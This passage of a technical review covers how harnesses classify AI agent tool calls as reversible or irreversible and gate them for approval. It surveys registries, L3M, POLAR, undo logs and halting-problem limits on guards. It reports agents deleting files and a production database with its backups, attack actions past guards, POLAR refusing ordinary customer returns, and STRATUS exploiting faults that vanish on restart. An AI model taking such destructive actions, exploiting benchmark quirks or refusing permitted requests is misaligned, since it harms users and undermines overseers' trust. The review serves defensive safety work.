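| R2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| R3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 32 |
| R4 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 73 |

The two classes differ for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The hints give the higher class for 85 of them and the lower class for 33. The classes match for the other 363 tools, but 280 of those are read-only. Among the 178 tools that the registry lists as able to change something, the hints give the same class for only 83, or 47%.

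In 43 cases one method gives R3 and the other R4, which hardly matters because a harness would hold the call either way. But for 61 tools the methods disagree on whether to run the call immediately or ask first. Following the hints would add a prompt for 41 of these tools that is unnecessary according to the registry, and skip a necessary one for the other 20. The most worrying are the ten tools that have a read-only hint and an R4 label. If the labels are right, a client that trusted those hints would run an irreversible action without any check.

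The hints match the registry least well for R1, the fast path for reversible changes. Of the 18 tools that the hints put in R1, the registry puts only seven there and gives ten a class that requires approval. Of the 28 tools that the registry classes as reversible, the hints put 16 in R4 because those tools are marked open-world.

The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only about half of the ratings matched. Both the labels and the hints can be wrong, so nobody knows how many of the 118 differences between them are errors in the hints.

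Regardless of the labels, no combination of hints produces R2, so the conversion cannot express "compensable". For the business trip, it assigns R4 to the flight hold, the hotel booking and the email, because each involves an outside company or person. The harness would then have to ask about a booking with free cancellation as if it were as final as a sent email. A different conversion could put some of these tools in R2, but only by guessing, because the hints contain nothing about cancellation or its cost.

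### Deriving the class from a tool's structure

A harness that controls how its tools work doesn't have to rely on anyone's description of them. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built this way at Amazon. It is written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can also check proofs. L3M's tools can reach files, networks and other programs only through a fixed set of interfaces, and the interfaces a tool uses are its *footprint*.

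Each interface has an *undo ceiling*, the strongest kind of undo available for its effects. From strongest to weakest, the ceilings are:

- *Read-only*, for effects that change nothing.
- *Reversible*, if the harness can restore what was there.
- *Agent-reversible*, if the harness can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the effect.
- *Irreversible*.

A tool's ceiling is the weakest ceiling in its footprint. If a tool reads a file, edits it and posts the result to a website, posting makes the whole tool irreversible. L3M turns the four ceilings into four review levels called jail, tame, feral and wild. An agent can use a tame tool without asking. A wild call normally goes to a second model for review, and to a human if the two models can't agree.

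The harness computes this level itself. A developer may declare a tool harder to undo than its footprint implies, but the harness will not start if any tool is declared easier to undo than its footprint supports. The harness treats any interface without a declared ceiling as wild. The rule also covers tools that the agent writes during its work. A program that only reads files and counts "TODO" comments can run without review, whereas a registry would return R4 for it until someone added a record.

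Somebody still has to be trusted to set the ceiling for each interface, but there are only a few dozen interfaces, and the people who maintain the harness can examine each one. L3M also records evidence for the ceilings, in some cases a formal proof.

In L3M, a tool becomes tame, whatever its ceiling, when the operator has limited in advance where every interface in its footprint can reach. Tame actions can still be irreversible. Uploading code to an approved repository and sending a request to an approved website are both tame, but Eisenach and colleagues state that neither can be undone. If an agent reads a secret key and uploads it to an approved repository, nobody can be sure of getting it back. A harness meant to separate reversible from irreversible actions should therefore use the ceiling and ignore the exception for tools with limited reach.

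A footprint also covers everything a tool could do, although most calls do much less. L3M treats every command an agent runs through its general command-line tool as wild, even one that only searches files for a word. The remedy is to provide narrower tools, such as L3M's separate search tool, which does the same job without review. This remedy isn't available for services run by other companies. A hotel booking reaches the harness only as a network request, so its footprint is the same whether the hotel charges a fee for cancelling, refunds everything or refuses to cancel. None of the four ceilings means compensable, so this method can't express that class either.

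### Classifying a write by the route it takes

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a simpler structural rule for software that runs *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. A file write counts as reversible if the software sends it through its own *transaction buffer*, which holds the change in memory and then either makes it final or discards it. Any other file write is irreversible, and so is a change to a remote object that the software cannot copy first.

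The harness can then class an action solely by the route it selected, so the same edit can belong to either class. It doesn't have to predict what a command will do to a disk, which Metere considers impractical because ordinary file systems don't expose enough information. In the Claude Code incident, the agent's own script deleted the files directly, so this rule would have classed the deletions as irreversible even if nobody had noticed the junctions.

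Metere's paper is not entirely consistent about which writes are irreversible. Its permissions table lists deleting, overwriting and truncating as irreversible, but under its routing rule an overwrite that goes through the buffer is reversible. The routing rule is the better guide, because the old contents survive as long as the buffer or a saved copy holds them. Once the buffer has made the change final, the software can undo it only from a saved copy, so an action labelled "reversible" can be undone only for a limited time, which the label doesn't indicate.

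Metere also counts an effect as reversible only if the software can restore the earlier state on its own, so the flight hold doesn't qualify, because cancelling it requires the airline's system. Like L3M, the scheme has no compensable class, so the hotel booking would also go to the gate. This is safe, but it means asking the traveller about two bookings they may have been happy to leave to the agent.

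### Searching for a way to undo the call

To classify an action, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for another action that would undo it. A person first writes down how the tools that change something relate to each other, for example that one tool cancels what another books. A language model can draft these facts, but POLAR doesn't use them until a person approves them. At each turn, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls that have run, so it doesn't depend on the model's account of what has happened.

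When the agent proposes a call, POLAR works backwards through these facts to find a sequence that would undo it. If the agent proposes several calls together, the search starts with the last one. Each step in the undo sequence gets a score according to one of five tiers:

| Tier | How the action relates to its undo | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses it exactly | *w* |
| T2 | It is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
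| T3 | Another tool compensates for it at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | It uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| T5 | It has an effect outside the system, such as a sent message | 0 |

The weight *w* is at most 1 and expresses how confident the person is in the stated relation. The loss is a fraction set in advance for each kind of cost, such as a cancellation fee. This method covers compensation in the most detail of the four. In the airline tests, no tool qualified for T1, because rebooking a cancelled trip produces a new reservation number and so doesn't restore the original reservation exactly.

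The score of a whole undo sequence π is the score of its weakest step *u*:

φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over all steps *u* in π

POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the best one scores below 0.80. Suppose an agent tries to change a traveller's baggage and move the flight to another day. Restoring the baggage scores 0.95. Moving the flight back has a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The sequence gets the lower of the two scores, 0.72, so POLAR refuses. With a loss of 0.1, the second step would score 0.81 and the calls would go ahead.

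Taking the minimum suits a gate, because one irreversible step reduces the whole score to zero. It is less suitable for measuring costs, because ten compensations that score 0.81 each give the same result as one, even though the traveller would pay ten fees. POLAR does add up the losses, but only to choose between sequences that have already passed the gate.

The score also combines cost and confidence in one number. A compensation that is certain to work but loses 20% scores 0.80, and so does a free one that the person is only 80% confident will work. A principal might accept a known fee but refuse a one-in-five chance that the cancellation fails. Keeping the two numbers separate would let the harness set a limit for each.

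The exact threshold matters too. In one set of logged airline decisions, 37% had at least one option that met the threshold of 0.80, but only 18% would have had one that met 0.85. Raising the threshold to 0.85 made no difference in retail. A high score also doesn't show that the undo works, because the version Kang and colleagues tested neither ran the undo sequence nor simulated the state after the proposed call.

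### Task reward and prevented harm

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Six models attempted 150 runs in each domain with POLAR and 150 without it. The benchmark gives a reward for completing the customer's task correctly, and the table shows how much the mean reward changed when POLAR was switched on:

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
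|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.111 | +0.182 | +0.110 | +0.109 | −0.073 | −0.119 |
| Retail | −0.100 | +0.029 | −0.033 | −0.026 | −0.242 | −0.209 |
| Telecom | +0.038 | +0.053 | −0.053 | 0.000 | +0.020 | −0.060 |

The reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the gains were in airline tasks, all for the weaker models. Retail rewards fell for five of the six models, and the two strongest models did worse in both airline and retail. For gpt-oss-120B, the mean retail reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A second analysis compared runs of the same task and found that only four gains and four losses were clearly different from zero. None of the six models is among today's strongest, and the pattern gives little reason to expect gains for stronger models.

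The reward depends on whether the agent completed the task, not on how bad a failure was, so changes in reward don't measure how much harm was prevented or caused. An agent that books the wrong seat and an agent that cancels a stranger's non-refundable ticket may both be scored as failures. A gate that stopped only the second mistake could be very valuable and barely change the average reward. Conversely, blocking an agent can raise its reward on any task where the right outcome is to change nothing, even if the blocked change was easy to undo.

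Another experiment weakens the case that the search produced the airline gains. Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to T1 relations. The airline tools have none, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The reward for Qwen3-8B still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of experiments. The difference is well within the margin of error, so blocking the weak model's changes may have helped it as much as the full version did.

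The 1,745 calls that POLAR blocked don't settle the question either, because nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless, or checked whether the customer had asked for them. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations. It blocked gpt-oss-120B from returning delivered items 150 times, although returning an item is an ordinary customer request. POLAR's score measures whether anyone could undo the return, not whether the customer wants it.

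These losses may come more from how POLAR used the score than from the score itself. In the tests, POLAR refused outright when the score was low. A gate would hold the return and ask the customer to confirm it, which in most cases would take one more message. POLAR has a setting that asks for this kind of consent, but Kang and colleagues withheld the comparative results for it because their surviving records conflicted. It is therefore still unknown how well the scores would work for choosing between the two paths.

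## Why an action's class is often wrong

When a harness labels a call reversible, it predicts that an undo will work later. It usually predicts this from the tool's name and arguments, before the call runs. Whether anyone can undo the call also depends on the state of the system when it runs, what other people do afterwards and how long the mistake goes unnoticed. Zhai and colleagues, however, assume that the class is settled before the call runs.

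Even a full record of the earlier state doesn't by itself make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log may hold that record while the principal has no way to write it back.

### Arguments that hide a write

The effect of a database command such as `SELECT close_account(42)` depends on a function that someone has added to the database. By default, such a function can do anything, including modifying the data, according to *Function Volatility Categories* in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

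When a function's author labels it as one that modifies nothing, PostgreSQL allows only SELECT commands inside it. According to the manual, this check is not completely reliable, because a SELECT command may call another function that does write.

A harness can't determine from a command's text alone whether the command writes to the database. Running the command in a read-only transaction is more reliable, because the database itself refuses ordinary writes, no matter which function attempts them. However, a read-only transaction does not prevent all writes to disk, according to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* documentation.

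Optional arguments cause the same problem in simpler tools. During Waghmare and Sufi's review of their registry, an AI assistant recommended classifying a browser search tool as "no effect". It had missed an option that saves the output to a file.

### State that the call does not show

In the Claude Code incident, the agent's script would have been harmless in a folder without junctions. The junctions were on the disk, so nobody could have found them by reading the command.

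A delete command also doesn't show whether the data is backed up. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described how Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and a current syllabus during a page-numbering task. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files survived because Dropbox still had copies. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that, according to the founder of PocketOS, the startup's backups were on the same volume as its live data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion also spread to the backups' records, which made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Before a harness counts a deletion as reversible, it should find the backup, check its date and confirm that the same command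 can't remove it.

Hidden state can also make a normally reliable undo incomplete. Git records changes to a project in units called commits, and Waghmare and Sufi's registry classes the commit tool as restorable because a "soft reset" undoes the commit. They tested this on small repositories, with two versions of each scenario. After an ordinary commit, the reset restored everything they measured. After a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work, it restored the branch and the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. Without those markers, the next commit would not record that it joins the two lines. The commit tool should therefore be classed as restorable only when no merge is in progress, which the harness could check by looking for the markers before the call.

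Deleting later text may not fully restore even the agent's own context, because the server that runs the model may keep intermediate results (*KV state*) from text it has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on seven families of open-weight models, in which KV state left over from an abandoned branch changed a decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the request no longer contained the abandoned text. According to the paper, the problem is likely mainly where a server keeps one session open across the rewind, so starting a new session should avoid most of it.

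### Later changes by other people

Suppose that an agent edits a shared document, a colleague then edits it too, and the user asks the harness to undo the agent's edit. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of doing this on four versions of a text file:

| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole saved file | Put it back only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
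| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left as it is | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left as it is | File left as it is |

All four files gave the same results. A *three-way merge* compares the original, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's change from later ones. If the changes overlap, a person has to decide.

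A test that only compared the restored file with the original would have given the first method a perfect score, even when it erased a colleague's work. The same thing happened in a small database, where the agent created a table and another user added a row. The standard undo, deleting the table, returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the row. In Git, the command to go back one commit removed a colleague's later commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In both cases, a guard that first checked for later changes blocked the undo, which preserved the other person's work. A restoration test therefore has to check that the agent's mistake is gone and that everyone else's work is still there.

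Saving the old values can make an otherwise irreversible tool reversible. The registry puts the database's update tool in R4, its highest class, because the tool commits each change before it returns. Waghmare and Sufi saved the old values before the update, then ran a reverse update that applied only if the row still held what the agent had written. The reverse update restored the row even when someone had changed a different row in the meantime. If someone had changed the same row, it left the newer value in place.

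These experiments used small test files and databases. Every later change was finished before the undo began, so the results don't show what happens when a colleague saves a file while the harness is restoring it. The recovery code was part of the test harness, so a team that installs only the classifier would have to write its own.

### Undo windows and permission to restore

Some actions become irreversible because time passes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classifies a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible and a released wire transfer as irreversible. Kang and colleagues account for this by counting an undo that depends on a condition only while that condition holds in the current state.

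The window also has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake. A 48-hour window is too short for a deletion made at six on Friday evening and discovered at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later.

Railway's 48-hour undo window covered deletions made in the dashboard but not those made through the API. Another customer had lost a volume because of this gap before PocketOS was affected. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, the customer asked the company to restore the volume, which had been deleted on 13 April, and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that the window now covered API deletions too.

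Railway added an undo window to its delete operation without changing the operation's name, so a registry entry written in April would have been out of date in May. The outdated "irreversible" label would only have caused unnecessary prompts. If Railway had instead removed an undo window, an outdated "reversible" label would have let permanent deletions run unchecked. Labels for other companies' tools therefore need a date and regular rechecking.

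The principal may also be unable to restore something, as PocketOS was, and an agent can even cause this. If it removes a user's administrator rights, granting them again is an exact inverse, but the user may no longer have permission to do that. The harness has to check that the principal will still be able to run the inverse after the call, which is harder than checking that an inverse exists.

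### Disclosure, and disagreement about labels

Researchers disagree about whether a second message can make up for the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a recovery system for agents that operate graphical programs, counts a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation message can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

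Sending an email can be reversible or irreversible, depending on the message. If an agent announces the wrong meeting time, a quick correction probably repairs most of the damage, but if it sends someone's passport number to a stranger, a correction can't undo the disclosure. The same email tool can do both, so a single label for the whole tool has to be "irreversible".

Side effects are harder to classify. Closing a support ticket may automatically email everyone who follows it. Waghmare and Sufi ignore these incidental notifications and classify the action by whether the principal can reopen the ticket. They acknowledge that the line between intended and incidental disclosure needs clearer guidance. A stricter harness would need to know which tools send notifications, and a tool call's arguments often don't show that.

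This ambiguity contributed to the disagreement between Sufi's ratings and the registry's draft labels. Sufi examined 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the labels for 75 of the 148 tools (51%), were higher for 67, and were lower for six.

The 51% doesn't measure the registry's accuracy. Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches, from an AI assistant's suggestions. Some of the suggestions were wrong, so a mismatch doesn't show which label is right, and matching labels may both be wrong. Some mismatches come from different assumptions, for example about whether an outsider might have seen a change.

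The match rate is also lower because the sample included every tool labelled R1 or R2 but only about a tenth of those labelled R0, the read-only class, where agreement was high. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the rate to about 74%, though it still wouldn't measure accuracy.

The review kept only one of the 31 tools that the registry labelled R1, meaning reversible, in that class. Across R0 and R1 together, it moved 36 of 65 tools from classes that can run immediately to classes that need approval. It moved only two of 83 the other way. If the reviewer's stricter assumptions are right, the registry lets many actions run without approval that nobody could fully undo.

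### Steps that are harmless alone

A sequence of actions can be labeled wrongly even when every step is labeled correctly. An agent may save a script in a shared folder, which it can undo by deleting the file. But if a server runs every script in that folder at midnight, the script may make a payment that deleting the file won't reverse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends testing teams of agents as a whole, because their combined actions can do things that no single agent has permission to do.

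Waghmare and Sufi's session guard deals with one such sequence, in which the agent reads private data and then contacts an outside address. In their replay of recorded runs, the guard would have held all 29 identifiable attack actions, while the simpler rule of asking before every write would have held 18.

The whole gain depends on treating a web request as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web requests as ordinary reads, the guard also held only 18 of the 29. Its approval requests in the runs without an attack fell from 1,904 to 1,891.

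Both the benefit and the extra prompts were concentrated in tasks that used the messaging program Slack. The guard held 14 attack actions in those tasks and the write rule held three, so all 11 of the additional attack actions the guard held were in Slack. In the 21 Slack runs without an attack, the guard raised approval requests from 34 to 47 (38%). It reduced them from 28 to 24 in office tasks and made no difference elsewhere. The overall increase was only 0.5%, mainly because more than 90% of the runs without an attack were customer service tasks, where the two rules gave identical numbers. A company whose agents mostly read messages and web pages is likely to see an increase closer to the one in Slack.

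Because the runs were recordings, nobody could observe how the agent or the attacker would have responded to being stopped.

### Why no classifier can be right about every script

A script puts a whole sequence of steps into one tool call. To classify it in advance, the harness has to work out what it will do, and no program can do this correctly for every script. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, and Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, both derive this from the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish. The argument works by *reduction*, which means showing that a perfect classifier could be used to solve the halting problem:

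1. Suppose that a classifier C accepts any script, always returns an answer, and is always right about whether running the script would have an irreversible effect.
2. Take any program M and any input w. Write a script S that first simulates M on w, without letting M affect anything outside the simulation, and then sends an email.
3. If M finishes on w, S goes on to send the email. If M runs forever, S never reaches that step and has no irreversible effect.
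4. C therefore returns "irreversible" for S exactly when M finishes on w, so C solves the halting problem.

Nobody can write a program that solves the halting problem. Suppose a program H did. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would finish when given its own text. G runs forever if H predicts that the program would finish, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When G is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H doesn't solve the halting problem.

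Pérez-Acle describes a short script that is hard to classify. Adapted to email, the script checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and sends a message if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, so the script is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle's paper appeared in November 2026. Nobody had found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a trial run of any practical length would reveal nothing wrong with the script.

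Most harnesses stop a script after a fixed time, which makes it possible to determine whether the script will attempt an irreversible action. The harness can run the script in isolation until the limit and record what it tries to do. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every script. For any proposed checker, someone can write a script that runs the checker on the script itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The script sends an email if the checker clears it before time runs out, and otherwise does nothing. A much faster checker must therefore sometimes be wrong or decline to answer. A trial run can also give the wrong answer in practice, because a script that sends requests to a hotel's website may behave differently when the replies are simulated.

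These results concern the worst case. Amer and colleagues stress that they set no minimum for a checker's average error, and in Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, such hard cases were rare. The script that followed the Windows junctions was not mathematically hard to check, and a harness could have found the links by checking the disk. The results matter more when an attacker writes the script, because the attacker can look for cases that a particular checker gets wrong.

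A harness has three ways to live with the limit:

- **Restrict the language.** If every script must finish within a number of steps that the harness can calculate from its text, the harness can classify it by running it in isolation. Rules about a script's format don't help if the script can still compute anything. Removing access also works. A script with no network connection can't send an email, whatever else it computes.
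- **Stage the effects.** The harness can let the script run but intercept each effect before it becomes real. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions exactly, as long as it sees every action and can stop each one. The Goldbach script could then run for as long as the time limit allows, and the gate would hold the email if the script ever tried to send it.
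- **Default to irreversible.** The harness can send to the gate any script that it can neither restrict nor stage. This is safe but wasteful. If an agent can produce any script at all, every automatic check that blocks all the harmful ones must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

Staging is the most useful of these for general-purpose scripts, because the harness can classify each action as the script attempts it instead of predicting what the script will do. The harness can also check the current state of the backups, the undo window and the user's permissions. Staging works less well when the harm lies in what the script writes. If the script saves a program for another machine to run, and the monitor doesn't cover that machine, the harness must again judge a program by its text.

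### What each kind of mistake costs

Labelling a reversible action irreversible usually causes an unnecessary prompt. The opposite error lets an irreversible action run unchecked, which does harm only if the action was also a mistake. At PocketOS, a mistaken irreversible action ran unchecked and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

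A simple model shows how unsure the harness has to be before it should prompt someone. Let *p* be the chance that the action is irreversible, *m* the chance that it is a mistake, *L* the loss from an irreversible mistake, *c* the cost of a prompt and *r* the share of mistakes that people approve anyway. If *p* and *m* are independent and undoing a reversible action costs almost nothing, prompting is worthwhile when

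p > c / (m(1 − r)L)

Suppose that a prompt takes 30 seconds of a person's time, worth $0.50, and that one action in 10,000 is a mistake:

| Loss from an irreversible mistake | Share of mistakes people approve anyway | Prompt if the chance of irreversibility exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% | Never worthwhile |
| $100,000 | 50% | 10% |
| $1,000,000 | 50% | 1% |
| $100,000 | 95% | Never worthwhile |

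The figures are invented, but they show why one default doesn't suit every tool. For a production database, even a small doubt justifies a prompt. For a minor booking, the prompts may be a bigger burden than the mistakes they prevent. The last row shows what happens when people have stopped reading the prompts. Unnecessary prompts lead people to stop reading, so too many false "irreversible" labels eventually let real mistakes through as well.

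Reducing the number of prompts can also let attack actions through. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a rule that covered only high-severity actions cut approval requests in the runs without an attack to 1,087, but it held only nine of the 29 attack actions for approval.

A low error rate on ordinary tasks doesn't reduce the minimum expected loss from attackers, because they choose which actions to attempt. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that involve an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden action past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss that results. If one use in 1,000 involves an attacker, half of the attacks succeed, and each success causes at least $10,000 of damage, the expected loss is at least $5 per use.

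Users notice an unnecessary prompt immediately and complain about it, but nobody notices a wrong "reversible" label until someone needs the undo and it fails. Operators will therefore hear many more reasons to lower a class than to raise one. They can correct for this by regularly running the undo for every tool on the fast path, using test data that includes later edits and unusual states such as a half-finished merge.

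## Running reversible actions with a working undo

Few tools come with an undo that works in every situation, so the harness usually has to prepare one before it runs the call. The undo also has to work after a crash or a lost reply, and when a second agent is working on the same data.

### Saving the old state first

Suppose that an agent wants to edit a private file. On the fast path, the harness takes these steps:

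1. It writes the intended call to a log and marks it "pending".
2. It saves what the undo will need, such as the file's contents and permissions, or a note that the file did not exist yet.
3. It reads the saved copy back to confirm that the copy is complete.
4. It runs the call.
5. It adds the result to the log, including any reference number the undo needs, and marks the entry "completed".
6. It keeps the saved copy until a stated time, after which the change is final.

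If the harness crashes partway through, the "pending" entry means the call may or may not have run, so a person or program has to check.

Waghmare and Sufi require an operator who relies on saved copies to declare what the harness saves, how it restores the copies and how long it keeps them. Each log entry must also point to its copy. For step 3, the harness can compare *hashes*, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If the contents of two files differ, their hashes almost certainly differ too. *EvoUndo* (2026), which concerns agents that modify their own harness, checks saved files this way.

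Some coding agents already do much of this. L3M, by Eisenach and colleagues, saves a file's old contents in Git's storage before each write and groups the copies from each turn into one commit. OPENDEV, the agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), keeps a list of file changes with the earlier contents and lets the user undo the latest change with a single command. But it discards the oldest entries when the list is full, so if the agent makes many changes, a wrong one can drop off the list before anyone notices it.

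OPENDEV's list also covers only changes made through the agent's file tools, so it misses changes made by commands, such as when a package installer rewrites a project file. In the Claude Code incident, a script performed the deletion, so a list like this would not have contained any of the 48,218 live files.

### Ways to undo a change

| Technique | How the harness undoes the change | Main limit |
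|---|---|---|
| Private copy | It throws the copy away | It can't copy a live service, and merging the copy back can be hard |
| Snapshot | It writes the saved state back | It may overwrite later changes |
| Database transaction | It rolls back before the commit | Other users may have to wait, and the rollback is no longer available after the commit |
| Version control | It returns to an earlier version | It covers only files inside the repository |
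| Compensating action | It runs another action, such as a cancellation | The action may cost money, leave traces or fail |

Private copies and open transactions are the safest choice when available, because nobody else sees the change before it is final. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) built a data-analysis agent that adds a step's results to its workspace only after they pass validation. If a step fails, the harness discards the step's files and its part of the context, so later steps can't build on the mistake. The agent did 10.6% better than leading alternatives on benchmarks, but it combined several new techniques, so the gain can't be credited to the undo alone.

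*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the action beforehand, so it proposed letting the agent act first and giving the user an undo. For a database, this early system could either hold a transaction open until the user approved the result, or commit immediately and ask a language model to write a command that reversed the change. Holding the transaction open guarantees the undo but can slow other users down. The reverse command avoids this delay but may be wrong.

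GoEX tested reverse commands in a container, an isolated environment on the same computer. Copying the whole database there would have used a lot of computing resources, so the model also wrote a small imitation of it. These tests could catch simple mistakes, but if the model was wrong about how the database worked, the same error could appear in the action, the undo and the test.

For web services, GoEX kept a table of calls and their reverses. The model proposed any missing reverses, and GoEX then recorded in the table whether they worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, but even one mistake may be too many on a production database. They also let developers fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to those calls, which is the better option for a fast path. Even then, someone has to check the entries. One of their examples of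 an undo is deleting a sent Slack message, which doesn't help if recipients have already read it.

### Calling off a trip

Hotels and airlines don't let an agent hold a transaction open in their databases, so bookings need compensating actions. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, pair each step Tᵢ of a task with a compensating step Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the harness runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

In one example, an agent books a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the harness cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones, just as someone who created a folder and put a file in it has to remove the file before the folder. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which, so it can replan only the affected part of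 a trip.

For the business trip described earlier, the log might look like this when the client calls off the meeting:

| Action | What the harness saved | Undo | Available until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the seat | Hold reference and fare rules | Cancel the hold | Noon on Thursday |
| Book the hotel | Booking number and cancellation terms | Cancel and pay a $40 fee | 6 pm on Friday |
| Email the client | The unsent message | Delete the message | The gate releases it |

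The harness stops accepting new calls from the agent and deletes the unsent message. It then cancels the hotel and the seat, waiting for a confirmation each time. The two bookings don't depend on each other, so if it is nearly noon on Thursday, the harness should cancel the seat first. Finally, it records in the model's context that both bookings are cancelled and that the principal owes $40.

In their SagaLLM experiments, Chang and Geng used four planning problems about a wedding and a Thanksgiving dinner. They made no bookings, so the results don't measure how often cancellations succeed, but one problem illustrates why the log should be kept outside the model. Under the original plan, Pat reached the airport at 12:40. When a traffic alert arrived at 1 pm, DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which Pat set off for the airport after the alert. A model that loses track of completed steps in this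 way could also forget a booking it needs to cancel.

### Undoing failed repairs

STRATUS, a system that repairs faults in cloud services, provides the clearest evidence that undo can help an agent finish its task. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measure how bad a fault is with a severity score μ, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. A repair attempt can contain up to 20 commands. After the attempt, STRATUS keeps the changes only if

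μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

Otherwise, an "undo agent" reverses the commands, starting with the last. It just works through a list of recorded changes and makes no decisions, despite being called an agent.

For example, a service might start with a severity of 15. An attempt to install a faulty version of a program raises the severity to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the attempt and returns the severity to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that the severity never exceeds its starting level between attempts, because STRATUS restores the earlier state whenever an attempt ends with a higher severity than it began with. The proof assumes that the undo is exact and that only one agent makes changes at a time. It doesn't cover the severity during an attempt. Customers still experience the worse outage while the severity is at 30, and the undo can't recover any orders lost in that time.

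To test the value of undo, the researchers ran three versions of STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Undo, then retry | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, probably because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next one. The test covered only 13 problems and used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A stronger model might get more repairs right the first time and need undo less.

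On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. However, in eight of the benchmark's problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected programs. Real faults often come back after a restart.

### Redesigning tools so that they can be undone

STRATUS refuses any action that has no undo, unless it can replace the action with a reversible one. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, the tool moves the file to a backup volume instead. Designers can change many other tools in similar ways:

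- **Soft deletion.** The tool hides or moves an item and deletes it permanently only after a set time. Immediate permanent deletion becomes a separate tool that goes to the gate.
- **Versioned storage.** Each write creates a new version and leaves the old one in place. The agent must not have permission to delete old versions.
- **Drafts.** The agent can write and revise a message freely on the fast path, while sending it is a separate action that goes to the gate. The draft must be private, and no other program should send it automatically.
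- **Local copies.** If a service has no undo, the harness can save an item before deleting it. GoEX's designers suggest doing this for emails, although a restored email may lack its original labels or place in a conversation.

These changes use more storage, and some data should not stay recoverable for long. If a customer has a legal right to have personal data erased, moving it to a hidden folder is not enough. The company has to choose a retention time long enough to catch mistakes but short enough to meet its obligations.

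Being able to undo only file changes may not reduce approval prompts much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs with simulated saved copies of files, and 15 of the 59 actions that added text to a file met the conditions for running without approval. In the runs without an attack, this removed only one of 1,904 prompts. But those runs were mostly customer service tasks, which rarely involve editing files, so a coding agent would probably benefit more.

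### Tools with no registered compensation

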